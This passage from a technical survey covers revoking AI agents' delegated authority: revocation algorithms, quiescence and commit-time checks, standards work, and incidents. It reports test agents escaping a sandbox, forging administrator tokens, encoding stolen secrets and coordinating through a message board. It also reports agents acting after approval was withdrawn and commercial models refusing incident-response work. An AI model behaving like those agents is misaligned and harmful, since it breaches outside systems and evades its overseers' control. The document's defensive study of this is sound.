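These choices predate AI agents. In 2001, Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues published a classification of revocations, which VERA cites among earlier work on how revocations cascade.

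### Two withdrawals at once

The third case in the table can go wrong even if the software calculates each withdrawal correctly. Withdrawing only one of A's and B's delegations to C takes away nobody's authority, because the other delegation remains. If two servers each calculate one of these withdrawals from the same original graph and combine the results, the combined result will show that nobody loses authority. But with both delegations gone, neither C nor D has a path left.

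The software should instead remove all the withdrawn delegations, R, from the graph and calculate reach(G) \ reach(G \ R). Processing them one at a time also works if the second calculation starts from the updated graph.

Liu and colleagues tested the faulty method on 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in 200 random graphs. It missed at least one agent in about 21% of these sets. Random graphs don't show how often this would happen in practice, but the error is most likely during a serious incident, when an operator withdraws many delegations together.

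### The replay study

The researchers also ran workflows in LangGraph and recorded which agent called which. They ran each of 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times, producing 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent received work from more than one other agent. In 8 of the 25, agents from different organisations shared an agent.

They then replayed the traces and withdrew delegations. In all 320 cases where the affected agent had another source of authority, VERA's target preserved the agent, while the tree cascade revoked it. Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade produced the correct result in 36% and the cascade confined to one organisation in 49%. The confined cascade failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost authority.

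VERA's perfect score shows only that the program applies its own definition correctly, because the researchers used that definition to judge the answers. The 20 repeats of each cell were nearly identical, so there are effectively 25 observations, all from workflows the researchers chose. They also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 LangGraph applications by other developers, and 31 of those graphs had a node with more than one parent. Shared agents like C therefore seem to be common, although the graphs record the order of steps, not grants of authority.

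A company outside the workflow, such as D's hosting provider, may want to check a revocation itself, because a dishonest sender could omit B's delegation to make C look cut off. VERA has each agent's organisation sign a complete list of the delegations the agent has accepted. A second signed list names every agent with authority. The checking program rejected all 260 replayed revocations that left out a delegation and all 500 from unauthorised signers, but it cannot detect an organisation that signs a false list. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the target took about 2 milliseconds and checking the proof took 460 milliseconds. A verifier does this once per revocation, so it does not slow tool calls.

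### What the target leaves out

The formula assumes that one surviving path is enough for C to keep a right. If the company's policy requires both managers to approve an installation, C should lose that right as soon as either manager withdraws. VERA does not cover this kind of policy, or rules such as "two of three managers must approve".

Delivering revocations to verifiers is also outside VERA's scope. A verifier's answer is correct for the revocations it has received, but it may not have received all of them.

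The current graph may not contain enough information either. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) cites research showing that correct revocation can depend on the history of grants. For example, C might start a helper at 10:00, when only A has authorised C, and then receive B's delegation at 11:00. If the company withdraws A's delegation at noon, the graph still has a path from B through C to the helper. Whether the helper should keep running depends on whose authority C used to create it, which the graph does not record.

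### Work that outlives the delegation

Even when C rightly keeps its authority, some of the work it has started for A may have to stop. Zhou and Zhang give examples of what can go wrong: a cached result can remain after access to its source is lost, and a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. How much the company can still prevent depends on how far the work has got.

| State of an installation that A requested | What the company can still do |
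|---|---|
| C has only proposed it | Discard the proposal |
| It is in the deployment service's queue | Have the service refuse it before it starts |
| C has already passed part of it to D | Find and stop D's part as well |
| It is about to finish | Stop it only if the service checks authority once more |
| It is complete | Reverse it with a new, separately authorised action |

Stopping an agent can also start new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a program that starts a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The operator has to disable that task before stopping the agent. If a legitimate service depends on the signal, a trusted replacement has to take over first. Both steps require a record of what each agent has scheduled, started or delegated, which the paper recommends keeping throughout the agent's run.

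### Root-scoped quiescence

In the September 2026 preprint *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that a withdrawn grant can cause no further actions, a condition they call root-scoped quiescence. It applies to one root of authority, here the release manager's grant to A, so B's repairs can continue throughout.

The grant has a version number, called an epoch. Suppose it is at epoch 7 when the company discovers the planted instructions. The protocol then works as follows:

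1. **Cut.** The company's ledger retires epoch 7 in a single step. It also fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already in transit. From then on, the issuer refuses to create or extend any authority under epoch 7.
2. **Trace.** The company identifies the tasks, queued jobs, timers, credentials and reservations that rely on epoch 7.
3. **Fence.** Each service installs a rule at the point where it accepts actions, and refuses anything that relies on epoch 7.
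4. **Account.** Every job that the company traced must be closed or moved to another valid grant, and every message in transit must have a known end.
5. **Decide.** A separate verifier checks signed statements from all the services and gives a verdict.

The cut and the fence are separate because the company cannot change every service at the same instant. Suppose the cut happens at 12:00:00 and the deployment service puts its fence in place at 12:00:05. An installation that the service accepted at 12:00:03 goes ahead, but the service must issue a receipt for it. The service refuses an installation that arrives at 12:00:06. It uses the order of entries in its own log to determine whether an action came before or after the fence, so the services' clocks don't have to agree.

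Messages in transit need their own check because every service can honestly report that it has no work left while a message is still travelling. C might send D a request to redirect traffic and then report an empty outgoing queue. D might report an empty incoming queue a moment before the request arrives. In the protocol, each such message has a unique identifier, and the verifier requires

sent = listed at the cut = ended

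where each term is a set of identifiers. A message ends when the receiver accepts it into a job that the company is tracking, a fence rejects it, or it expires under a deadline that the receiver enforces. Comparing only the number of messages would not be enough, since a lost message and a duplicated one could cancel out.

Both managers may support the same job. Suppose C has queued a version of the payment program that contains A's new feature and B's repair, and either manager's approval is enough. The ledger can move the job to the security manager's current grant in one step, provided the operation stays the same. C cannot move it merely by relabelling it. If the policy requires both approvals, no replacement exists and the job must stop. This rule covers the joint-approval policies that VERA leaves out.

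### Three verdicts, and services that can't support a positive one

| Verdict | What the evidence shows | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every listed service has its fence, and all earlier work and messages have a known end | Rely on the old grant causing no new actions at these services |
| Not quiescent | A job or message is still live, or a service accepted an action after its fence | Stop the job or move it to another grant |
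| Indeterminate | Evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory | Obtain the evidence or isolate the service |

When some evidence shows live work and other evidence is missing, the evidence of live work determines the verdict. Waiting never turns either of the other verdicts into "quiescent". Even a "quiescent" verdict does not mean that C has stopped, that its task is finished or that anyone has undone earlier damage.

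The company cannot reach a positive verdict if a service exposes too little about its work. Suppose the outside monitoring service acknowledges cancellations but has no fence, no enforced deadline, and no way to check whether a job is still waiting. The company would see the same acknowledgement whether the service had deleted A's scheduled change or would still carry it out tonight, so no method based only on what the company sees can always tell the two cases apart. A broker in front of the service can block new requests, but it cannot show what the service accepted earlier. Since cancellation in MCP and A2A is only a request, many shutdowns that involve outside services would probably get an indeterminate verdict today.

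Zhu and Wang prove that a positive verdict is never wrong under their assumptions, which include that the list of services is complete and that no action can bypass the fences.

Their software produced the expected outcome in all 17 test scenarios. In the most informative comparison, a worker had already scheduled an action when the test began. With only a cancellation, the action went ahead in both runs, even though the worker had acknowledged the cancellation. It also went ahead in the one run with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the ledger's protected service refused the action in both runs. A separate checking program confirmed all 17 results. It also rejected all 44 traces that the researchers had altered, even though they had recalculated the hashes to hide the changes.

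All this ran on a local ledger with test records as the actions, and no real provider was contacted. The results support the protocol's logic, but they don't show that a hosting provider could install such a fence or would agree to. The protocol can also wait indefinitely, because the verdict stays indeterminate for as long as a service is unreachable.

### Six stages of a revocation

A fence helps only if it reaches every place where a service accepts actions. In the Keycloak experiment by Liu and colleagues, one receiver stored the revocation but its gateways never got it. Their October 2026 paper, *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divides a revocation into six stages to show where this can happen:

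| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| 1 | The sender has queued a signed event |
| 2 | The receiver has acknowledged the event |
| 3 | The receiver has checked and stored it |
| 4 | Every listed gateway has blocked the agent and returned a receipt |
| 5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through those gateways during a fixed period |

The revocation is complete when stages 0, 4 and 5 hold. Stages 1 to 3 are only evidence of progress.

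The researchers repeated the test with a different policy engine and a different tool for breaking the connection, and again 112 of the 225 calls took effect. The repeat used the same set of calls on a single machine, so it is evidence only that the fault does not depend on their own gateway code.

Their monitoring program fixes the list of gateways, the calls and the observation period in advance. It then reports a revocation as complete within those limits, partly enforced, indeterminate or violated. If a gateway lets an action through and sends its receipt later, the verdict stays "violated". Checking the evidence from eight gateways usually took just over a millisecond, but storing receipts from 1,024 gateways took 3.8 seconds, so a large deployment would need to store them in batches.

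Stage 5 covers only the period that someone watches. A gateway the company forgot to list, or a call that arrives a minute after the period ends, could still cause harm. A fence refuses every later request, with no time limit, but it may be badly configured, so the company should install fences and also watch for actions that get past them.

### Ending authority with the subtask

There is less to revoke in an emergency if temporary permissions have already ended. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes how PORTICO ends temporary permissions for coding agents. In the paper's example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file, that file's test and the command that runs the test. The task's written contract lists a second source file the agent may request.

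When the agent requests the second file, PORTICO gives it one temporary handle for reading and another for writing. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes both handles from the list of tools shown to the model and rejects any attempt to reuse them. Reopening access requires a new event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval or a new subtask, and the agent's own statement that it still needs the file is not enough.

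Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. After the subtasks had ended, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse the old permissions, while the other system allowed all 10. The design nearly guarantees this result, so the more useful finding is that withdrawing the permissions did not harm the work. The sample is small, someone has to write a contract for every task, and PORTICO can't make the agent forget what it read in the file.

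The test system handled one request at a time. If an agent makes several requests at once, PORTICO may approve a write just before the subtask ends, and the write may happen just after. To prevent this, the system has to put the requests and the withdrawal of permission in a single order, or check the permission again immediately before the write.

### Checking authority when the action takes effect

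That last check is the subject of a second paper. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, in which a service checks authority in the same indivisible step that makes an action permanent. For one of C's installations, the deployment service would need evidence that:

- a current approval covers this exact installation
- the facts behind the approval, such as the version of the production settings, have not changed
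- earlier steps, such as tests, are complete
- the program, version and server in the request match the approval
- nobody has cancelled the task that the request belongs to.

Before it acts, a service must find a single approval that passes every check. Suppose the release manager approves an installation while the production settings are at version 7. The settings change to version 8, and the manager approves the installation again but then withdraws the second approval. A service that checks separately for an active approval and for an approval of version 8 would go ahead, although no active approval covers version 8. Formally, the condition is ∃J ∀s valid(J, s), where J is an approval and s is a check. The weaker condition ∀s ∃J valid(J, s) would let a different approval pass each check.

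Santos-Grueiro found 17 related vulnerabilities, all published and fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In each, an approval did not cover what the agent then did. In 12, the approval had never covered the action, and in the other five, something changed after the approval. In one of those five, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 vulnerabilities were in OpenClaw, so the set is not a fair sample of agent software. None of the 17 involved mixing evidence from two approvals, a fault that appeared only in constructed tests.

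### Whether the agent can do the checking

An agent could in principle check its own authority before acting. To test this, Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. During a task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The services did not check authority themselves. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task with an unauthorised action.

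| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. Without a signal, some unauthorised actions were unavoidable because the agent could not find out that the owner had withdrawn the approval. The status tool would have revealed the change, but only GPT-5.6 Sol used it consistently. The company should therefore notify its agents of revocations to avoid wasted work, but it cannot rely on them to check for revocations themselves.

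A notice can also arrive too late. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, pauses for a person's approval and then performs the action without checking again. When the owner changed something in between, the model had no chance to react, and all 28 affected actions went ahead without authority. In matching runs, an added check at the tool and the service blocked all 28.

Refusing an action does not have to end the task. In another experiment, agents had to fix bugs and publish the result, but the owner withdrew permission to publish to production partway through. When nothing checked that permission, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. The code passed its tests every time, so anyone who looked only at the tests would have counted these runs as successes. With the check, none of the 12 runs published to production, and 11 published to a separate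 test site instead. The instructions had named the test site as a fallback, so the company would have to plan such alternatives in advance.

The service's perfect record in these tests was guaranteed because it enforced the same rule that the experiment used to label actions as unauthorised. The service also relies on complete mediation, meaning that every action must be checked, and on a policy that lists every relevant fact.

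### When another service holds the approval

The check is simplest when one database holds both the approval and the resource that the action changes. If the company's approvals are in one service and its installations in another, an approval can be revoked between the check and the installation. Santos-Grueiro's CommitGate handles this with a reservation, which is a signed, short-lived, single-use permission for one exact action. The approval service issues the reservation, and the deployment service uses it up in the same step as the installation.

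A reservation can remain usable after the approval behind it is revoked. If it lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the correct time, the deployment service can use it for at most τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, this is 1.002 seconds. A shorter lifetime reduces this delay but makes more legitimate actions fail. With the two services on separate cloud machines and 16 workers changing different records, about 97% of actions finished within a 100-millisecond reservation and practically all within 300 milliseconds. When all 16 tried to change the same record, only one could succeed, because its change made the other reservations out of date.

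A one-second reservation would be short enough for C's installations, which take minutes and happen a few times a day, and it would rarely fail. The company could use the same method for traffic changes at D, but only if the hosting provider builds the final check into its own service. To remove even the one-second delay, either the approval service would have to be able to recall a reservation, or both services would have to commit the action together. Committing together would stop installations whenever either service was down.

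## Incidents in which access had to be withdrawn

A revocation delay of one second helps only after someone has decided to revoke, and in a real incident that decision can come days or weeks after the misuse begins. Total exposure is therefore the detection time, from the first misuse until someone notices it, plus the revocation time, from then until the access ends.

In the Salesloft Drift and Vercel breaches, thieves used tokens that people had granted to AI products. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents that OpenAI was testing misused the access they had and then obtained much more.

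### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Its customers gave it OAuth tokens for other services, mainly Salesforce, where companies keep client records. Paganini (2025) reports in *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* that hackers breached Salesloft and stole these tokens, including refresh tokens. Refresh tokens can be used to get new access tokens, so the thieves might have kept their access even after the stolen access tokens expired.

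The misuse of the stolen OAuth tokens began by 8 August and lasted until at least 18 August. The thieves deleted their query jobs to make detection less likely, according to ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025). Field Effect's *Threat actors target Salesforce instances via Salesloft Drift integration* (2025) reports that Salesloft confirmed the breach on 19 August and revoked every connection between Drift and Salesforce the next day. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* (2025) puts the number of affected customers at up to 700, and BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations* (2025) at more than 700.

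Any customer could have removed its own Drift connection, but only Salesloft and Salesforce could cancel all of them at once. When they did, customers whose tokens nobody had misused also lost access. Salesloft told customers to reauthenticate (Daily Security Review, *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign*, 2025), and Drift was also removed from Salesforce's app marketplace (Wiz, 2025).

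The revocation of 20 August did not cover Drift's other connections, because Salesloft's first assessment of who was affected was too narrow. On 28 August Google confirmed that the thieves had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the integration, according to Security Affairs' *Google* (2025). The e-mail tokens had apparently stayed valid for eight days after the Salesforce revocation, although the only misuse Google reported was on 9 August.

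The thieves had also copied credentials out of the Salesforce records, including Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable these credentials. Only the customers could replace them, one system at a time, and only after learning of the theft. Cloudflare learned of it three days after the revocation. The Stack (2025) reports that Google eventually advised customers to treat every credential linked to Drift as compromised.

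### Vercel, spring 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. According to Vercel (2026), its incident began with a breach at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool that one Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account and then reached Vercel's internal systems. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Context.ai said the attacker appears to have used a stolen OAuth token to enter Vercel's Workspace.

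Context.ai noticed an intruder in its Amazon cloud account in March 2026 and blocked the access. It later emerged that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. Blocking the intruder protected Context.ai's own systems, but the copied tokens still worked at Google.

Trend Micro (2026) dates the first use of the token at Vercel to March and Vercel's public disclosure to 19 April. Between those dates, the attacker searched customers' environment variables, the settings in which applications often keep keys and passwords. On 10 April OpenAI reportedly warned a Vercel customer about a leaked API key, but Trend Micro has only one source for this. An earlier version of Trend Micro's article dated the start of the intrusion to around June 2024, so the early part of the timeline is uncertain.

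The employee, Vercel's Workspace administrators, Context.ai and Google could each have cancelled the token. Context.ai learned of the intrusion first, but it said that Vercel was not its customer. It therefore probably had no contract requiring it to warn Vercel, and the two companies were unlikely to have set up a Shared Signals stream.

By April, Vercel had to secure the account as well as cancel the token, because an attacker who has taken over an account may have other ways into it. The exposed secrets had to be handled separately. BeyondMachines' *Vercel Discloses Internal System Breach Following Third-Party OAuth Compromise* (2026) advises Vercel's customers to look for the Context.ai application in their own Google administration console, revoke its access, and then replace every exposed key and token.

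### OpenAI's first revocation, 5 July 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The technical report by OpenAI describes how agents escaped the test environment through flaws in shared software and broke into Hugging Face to look for solutions to their tasks. The agents used credentials from several sources:

| How the agents got the credential | Example | How someone could cancel it |
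|---|---|---|
| OpenAI supplied it | Shared credential for Artifactory, a server that provides software packages | OpenAI revokes it |
| They found it on the internet | 14 Hugging Face user tokens with permission to write | The user or Hugging Face revokes it |
| They took it from Hugging Face's systems | Credentials for its private network, cloud accounts and source code | Hugging Face replaces it at each system |
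| Artifactory issued it without a login | Access tokens valid for one year | OpenAI revokes the tokens and closes the address that issues them |
| They forged it with a stolen signing key | Administrator tokens for Artifactory | OpenAI replaces the signing key |

On 26 June, agents turned the shared Artifactory credential into an administrator token and created administrator accounts for themselves. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning. Responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

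The agents' activity overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. The next day responders found the compromise, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They also removed the shared credential from new test runs and blocked the flaw the agents had used.

This revocation had some effect. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents' next attempts to become administrators failed, and they did not succeed until 13 July. But OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight UTC the agents reached the internet again. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that they also started a new message board at an Artifactory address that required no login. A credential broker could have kept the shared credential away from the agents in June, but it would not have closed these routes, which needed no credential.

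### Hugging Face cuts off the agents

Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent obtained credentials from one of Hugging Face's production machines. Within half an hour the credentials were on the agents' message board, and agents in other test runs used them. Stopping the agent that found them would therefore not have ended the misuse.

Hugging Face did not know whose agents these were, so it could act only on its own systems. The last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. This date comes from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026).

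Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. The company advised all its users to replace their access tokens. That is a lot of work for users whose tokens nobody had touched, but the company was still assessing the damage.

The agents had hidden much of what they copied by encoding it. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. If Hugging Face had revoked only the credentials found by the simple search, most of the stolen ones would have stayed valid.

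Hugging Face used language models to go through more than 17,000 logged events and identify the affected credentials, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack data, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own servers. A company that plans to rely on a model for this work should test it on real attack logs beforehand.

The agents had also copied a key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens, so they could make valid tokens. To stop this, the company has to replace the signing key and have every verifier reject the old one, because the agents could make a new token each time it cancelled one. Rejecting the old key also invalidates every legitimate token signed with it.

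### OpenAI's second response, 19 July

OpenAI had the same problem with Artifactory. On 13 July, agents stole Artifactory's signing key and forged an administrator token. They left the key material in a part of the server that anyone on the network could read. On 19 July, agents running a different model, who had played no part in the theft, found the key material and also gained administrator access.

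A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. By 14:43 the agents were using stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store. At 16:48 an agent created another administrator account. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 and deleted the new account at 00:55 the next morning. Early on 20 July they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

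Later on 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Until then OpenAI had not known that its agents were behind the intrusion. Hugging Face had shut the agents out seven days earlier, while OpenAI was still running the tests. It had also replaced two of the credentials during its own response.

The companies themselves reported these times. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. They studied the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July and did not assess OpenAI's response.

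### Thieves and misbehaving agents

Revoking credentials works better against someone who has stolen them than against an agent that is misbehaving. The Drift agent was behaving properly, so customers could reconnect it with new tokens once the old ones stopped working. Shutting Drift down would not have stopped the thieves, because they had their own copies of the tokens.

OpenAI's agents lost their credentials on 5 July and started looking for other ways to get access. New credentials would have given the same agents another chance to misuse them, so the operator has to stop the agents as well. It must also look beyond the credentials it issued, because the agents' own administrator accounts, the tokens they found on the internet and the keys they stole would all have kept working after the shared credential was revoked. In the running example, a company that cuts off A should look for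 accounts that A created and credentials that A found.

The difference hardly mattered to Hugging Face, because it could refuse the stolen credentials no matter who was using them. But it could not stop the agents from trying elsewhere.

### Detection time and revocation time

The table divides each exposure into the time before and after the first dated sign that someone had noticed the misuse. Where a company may have suspected a breach before confirming it, the detection time is an upper limit.

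| Misused access | Detection time | Revocation time | Longer part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift's tokens for Salesforce | Up to 11 days | About 1 day | Detection |
| Drift's tokens for Google e-mail | Up to 19 days | Less than a day after confirmation | Detection |
| Vercel employee's Google account | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Artifactory, from 26 June | About 1 day | About 8 days | Revocation |
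| Hugging Face's production systems | Probably at least 43 hours | Probably at most 14 hours | Detection |
| Artifactory, from 13 July | About 6 days | 5.5 hours until OpenAI began stopping the agents | Detection |

The figures for Hugging Face are estimates. The agents first obtained production credentials about 58 hours before their last action. Hugging Face said in its statement of Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July. Several of its security tools had produced signals over the weekend, according to noze, but nobody had connected them or raised their priority. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

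The exception in the table is Artifactory in June, where the revocation itself took less than a day. Most of the 8 days passed because the on-call staff had decided that the test could continue, and a faster revocation method would not have changed that decision. They knew that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but may not have known that the agents were administrators.

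Whether faster revocation would have limited the damage varies by case:

- **Drift:** Probably not for the Salesforce data, since the last reported misuse was on 18 August, the day before Salesloft confirmed the breach. Faster warnings would have given customers more time to replace the copied keys.
- **Vercel:** The record does not show this. The published dates do not establish when Vercel ended the attacker's access, or whether the attacker first used the token before or after Context.ai blocked the intrusion.
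- **Hugging Face:** Also unclear. The agents downloaded source code at about 00:50 UTC on Monday, and the company has not said whether it had noticed them by then.
- **OpenAI on 19 July:** Probably. The agents read the 956 secrets more than two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It estimates in hindsight that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Responders are now also expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert from this system is false.

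Under a similar rule, the alert at 12:03 on 19 July would have led to a pause well before 14:43. Like a verifier that fails closed, the rule will interrupt legitimate work when there is a false alarm. Responders would still have had to replace the Artifactory signing key.

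## How settled and how widely used the standards are

In these incidents, companies mostly revoked access inside their own systems. To cut off an agent across many products, or at another company, an operator depends on standards that others have also implemented. Some of these standards are more than ten years old, and others are drafts that may expire before anyone uses them.

Five criteria help in judging a standard: its formal status, whether independent teams have implemented it, whether tests show that their products work together, whether anyone has analysed its security, and how many people use it. A standard can do well on some and badly on others. Token exchange is a finished IETF standard, but it lets a dishonest agent splice together parts of different delegation chains. SPIFFE is widely used, although the IETF has never published it as a standard.

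### Formal status

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, but many are never adopted by a working group. If a group adopts a draft, it takes over responsibility for the text. Once the group considers the draft finished, it holds a last call for comments and sends the draft to the IETF's steering group, which decides whether to publish it as an RFC.

| Standard | Formal status, early October 2026 | Identity | Delegation | Revocation |
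|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token revocation (RFC 7009) | IETF standard since 2013 | No | No | Yes, at the client's request |
| OAuth token introspection (RFC 7662) | IETF standard since 2015 | No | No | Yes, when the verifier looks up a token |
| OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693) | IETF standard since 2020 | No | Yes | Left to each implementation |
| Transaction Tokens | Working group draft, due at the steering group in December | Carries it | Within one trust domain | Only through short lifetimes |
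| SPIFFE | Specification of an open-source project, outside the IETF | Yes | No | By refusing renewal |
| WIMSE | Working group drafts, some in last call | Yes | No | By refusing renewal |
| AIMS | Working group draft, adopted by September | Yes | Through OAuth | Through Shared Signals, with no time limit |
| Shared Signals | Final OpenID Foundation specification since September 2025 | No | No | Reports it, with no deadline for acting |
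| Global Token Revocation | Internet-Draft, version 06 expired in August | No | No | Yes, for everything a user has |
| MCP authorization | Optional part of the MCP specification | No | Through OAuth | The server must refuse invalid tokens |

Revocation has more finished standards than delegation does, but they were designed mainly for people's logins and ordinary applications. AIMS is the only entry that covers identity, delegation and revocation together. It combines other specifications to do this, so it will not be settled until they are.

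MCP similarly depends on OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. This is less risky than depending on a new design, because OAuth 2.1 mostly consolidates OAuth 2.0 and established security advice.

C would need identity chaining to get separate tokens at D for A's work and for B's. Identity chaining is further along than most of the newer standards work. According to Sweeney, the IETF approved it for publication in 2026.

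### The IETF's work on agents in 2026

On 1 June the OAuth working group held an online meeting about how to handle the many proposals for agents. George Fletcher, a participant, had asked Claude to find every recent draft on agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record that seven of them dealt with the mechanics of delegation, and that several authors had given unrelated proposals the same abbreviation, AIP. Fletcher, who had agreed to review one draft and found that it had no real content, asked how many of the drafts anyone had deployed and how many an AI had written.

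The group's chair replied that existing documents would come first. New proposals would need discussion on the mailing list and people who intended to implement and deploy them. Fletcher also worried that a broader scope would achieve little if "the same three people" did all the work.

Two days later the WIMSE group discussed the AIMS draft. Most speakers supported the work, and Carleton said that the question of how agents should authenticate came up in every conversation with large companies about MCP. Sheffer wanted the group to take up the draft soon, but said it felt like a "shopping list of standards". He could not tell whether WIMSE alone could cover a tool call or OAuth was also needed. For C, the answer would determine whether the company has one credential to revoke or two. According to the IETF notes, the chairs put off a call for adoption because the group first had to finish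 older documents.

On 4 June the steering group approved a new charter for the OAuth group, its first since January 2016. The charter text under review in May (IETF, *Web Authorization Protocol*) included new mechanisms or extensions for agents acting for users, including across several organisations. Mohamed Boucadair, a reviewer, asked for better troubleshooting and error reporting as delegation becomes more complex. This would also help with revocation, because looking up C's token shows a service only that it is inactive, not why.

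According to the charter history in the IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol* (2026), the group's target for sending OAuth 2.1 and Transaction Tokens to the steering group is December 2026. The 2016 charter set a target of July 2016 for token exchange, and the finished standard appeared in January 2020.

Kasselman and colleagues formally asked the WIMSE group to adopt their AIMS draft in July, at the IETF meeting in Vienna. Supporters outnumbered opponents, and by 9 September the IETF's record listed the draft as adopted and replaced by a working group version. Adoption gives the group a starting text that it can still change substantially. It doesn't make AIMS a protocol, because the draft defines no new one by design, and the June version was intended as an informational document.

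The group's older documents are closer to completion. The WIMSE credentials draft was in last call in July, and Campbell said the comments concerned details. According to the IETF notes, the authors hoped to finish that draft and the proof token draft before the November IETF meeting in San Francisco. The draft on HTTP message signatures was in last call by late August and was still receiving comments in September.

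The number of individual proposals keeps growing. Duende's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reported in August that, by one count, people had proposed more than 70 individual drafts for the OAuth group. That count includes drafts that aren't about agents, so it can't be compared directly with Fletcher's count of agent drafts. In the first week of September, people on the WIMSE mailing list discussed how to tie an OAuth token to the arguments of a single tool call, and how to tie authority to one exact action across a chain of programs (IETF, 2026).

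A company that implements an individual draft depends on its author to maintain the text. If the author loses interest, the draft expires and the company is left with software that nobody else supports. An adopted draft can also change, but a group works on it and will usually discuss the changes in public.

### Implementations, interoperability and security analysis

SPIFFE has the strongest implementation record of the identity standards. Kasselman and colleagues, who come from companies such as AWS, Okta and OpenAI, call it widely deployed and operationally mature. Their view is informed by practice, but it isn't a count of deployments. SPIFFE has also adopted WIMSE's identity token format, which is still in draft, so late changes at the IETF could affect SPIFFE users.

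OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake offer a credential exchange called workload identity federation. At the July meeting, Richer, who chairs the WIMSE group, said that the three existing implementations differed and that the group should look into it. If the company moves A, B and C from API keys to this method, it should test how quickly it can cut off an agent at each provider.

Shared Signals has a final specification, but its interoperability profile was still a draft in July, and it doesn't guarantee that two conforming products can exchange a revocation.

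In July 2025, the WIMSE group was still deciding how to analyse its protocol's security. In IETF's *WIMSE Working Group Meeting* (2025), Sheffer asked for examples of protocol documents with good security analyses and for reports from people implementing the drafts. One suggestion was to state which properties the protocol provides, such as integrity and confidentiality, without a formal analysis. Kasselman proposed contacting the people who analysed FAPI, a high-security version of OAuth used in finance.

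A year later, Jonathan Hoyland asked whether an attacker could remove the signature from a response if response signatures were optional. Sheffer said this depended on how each operator configured the system. For example, a compromised proxy could give C a false answer when it asks the deployment service whether an installation has stopped. To detect the false answer, the company would have to require signed responses, not just support the specification.

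A standard can be years old and still need this kind of analysis. Token exchange had been a standard for six years when the write-up on chain splicing reached the OAuth group.

### NIST's project on agent identity

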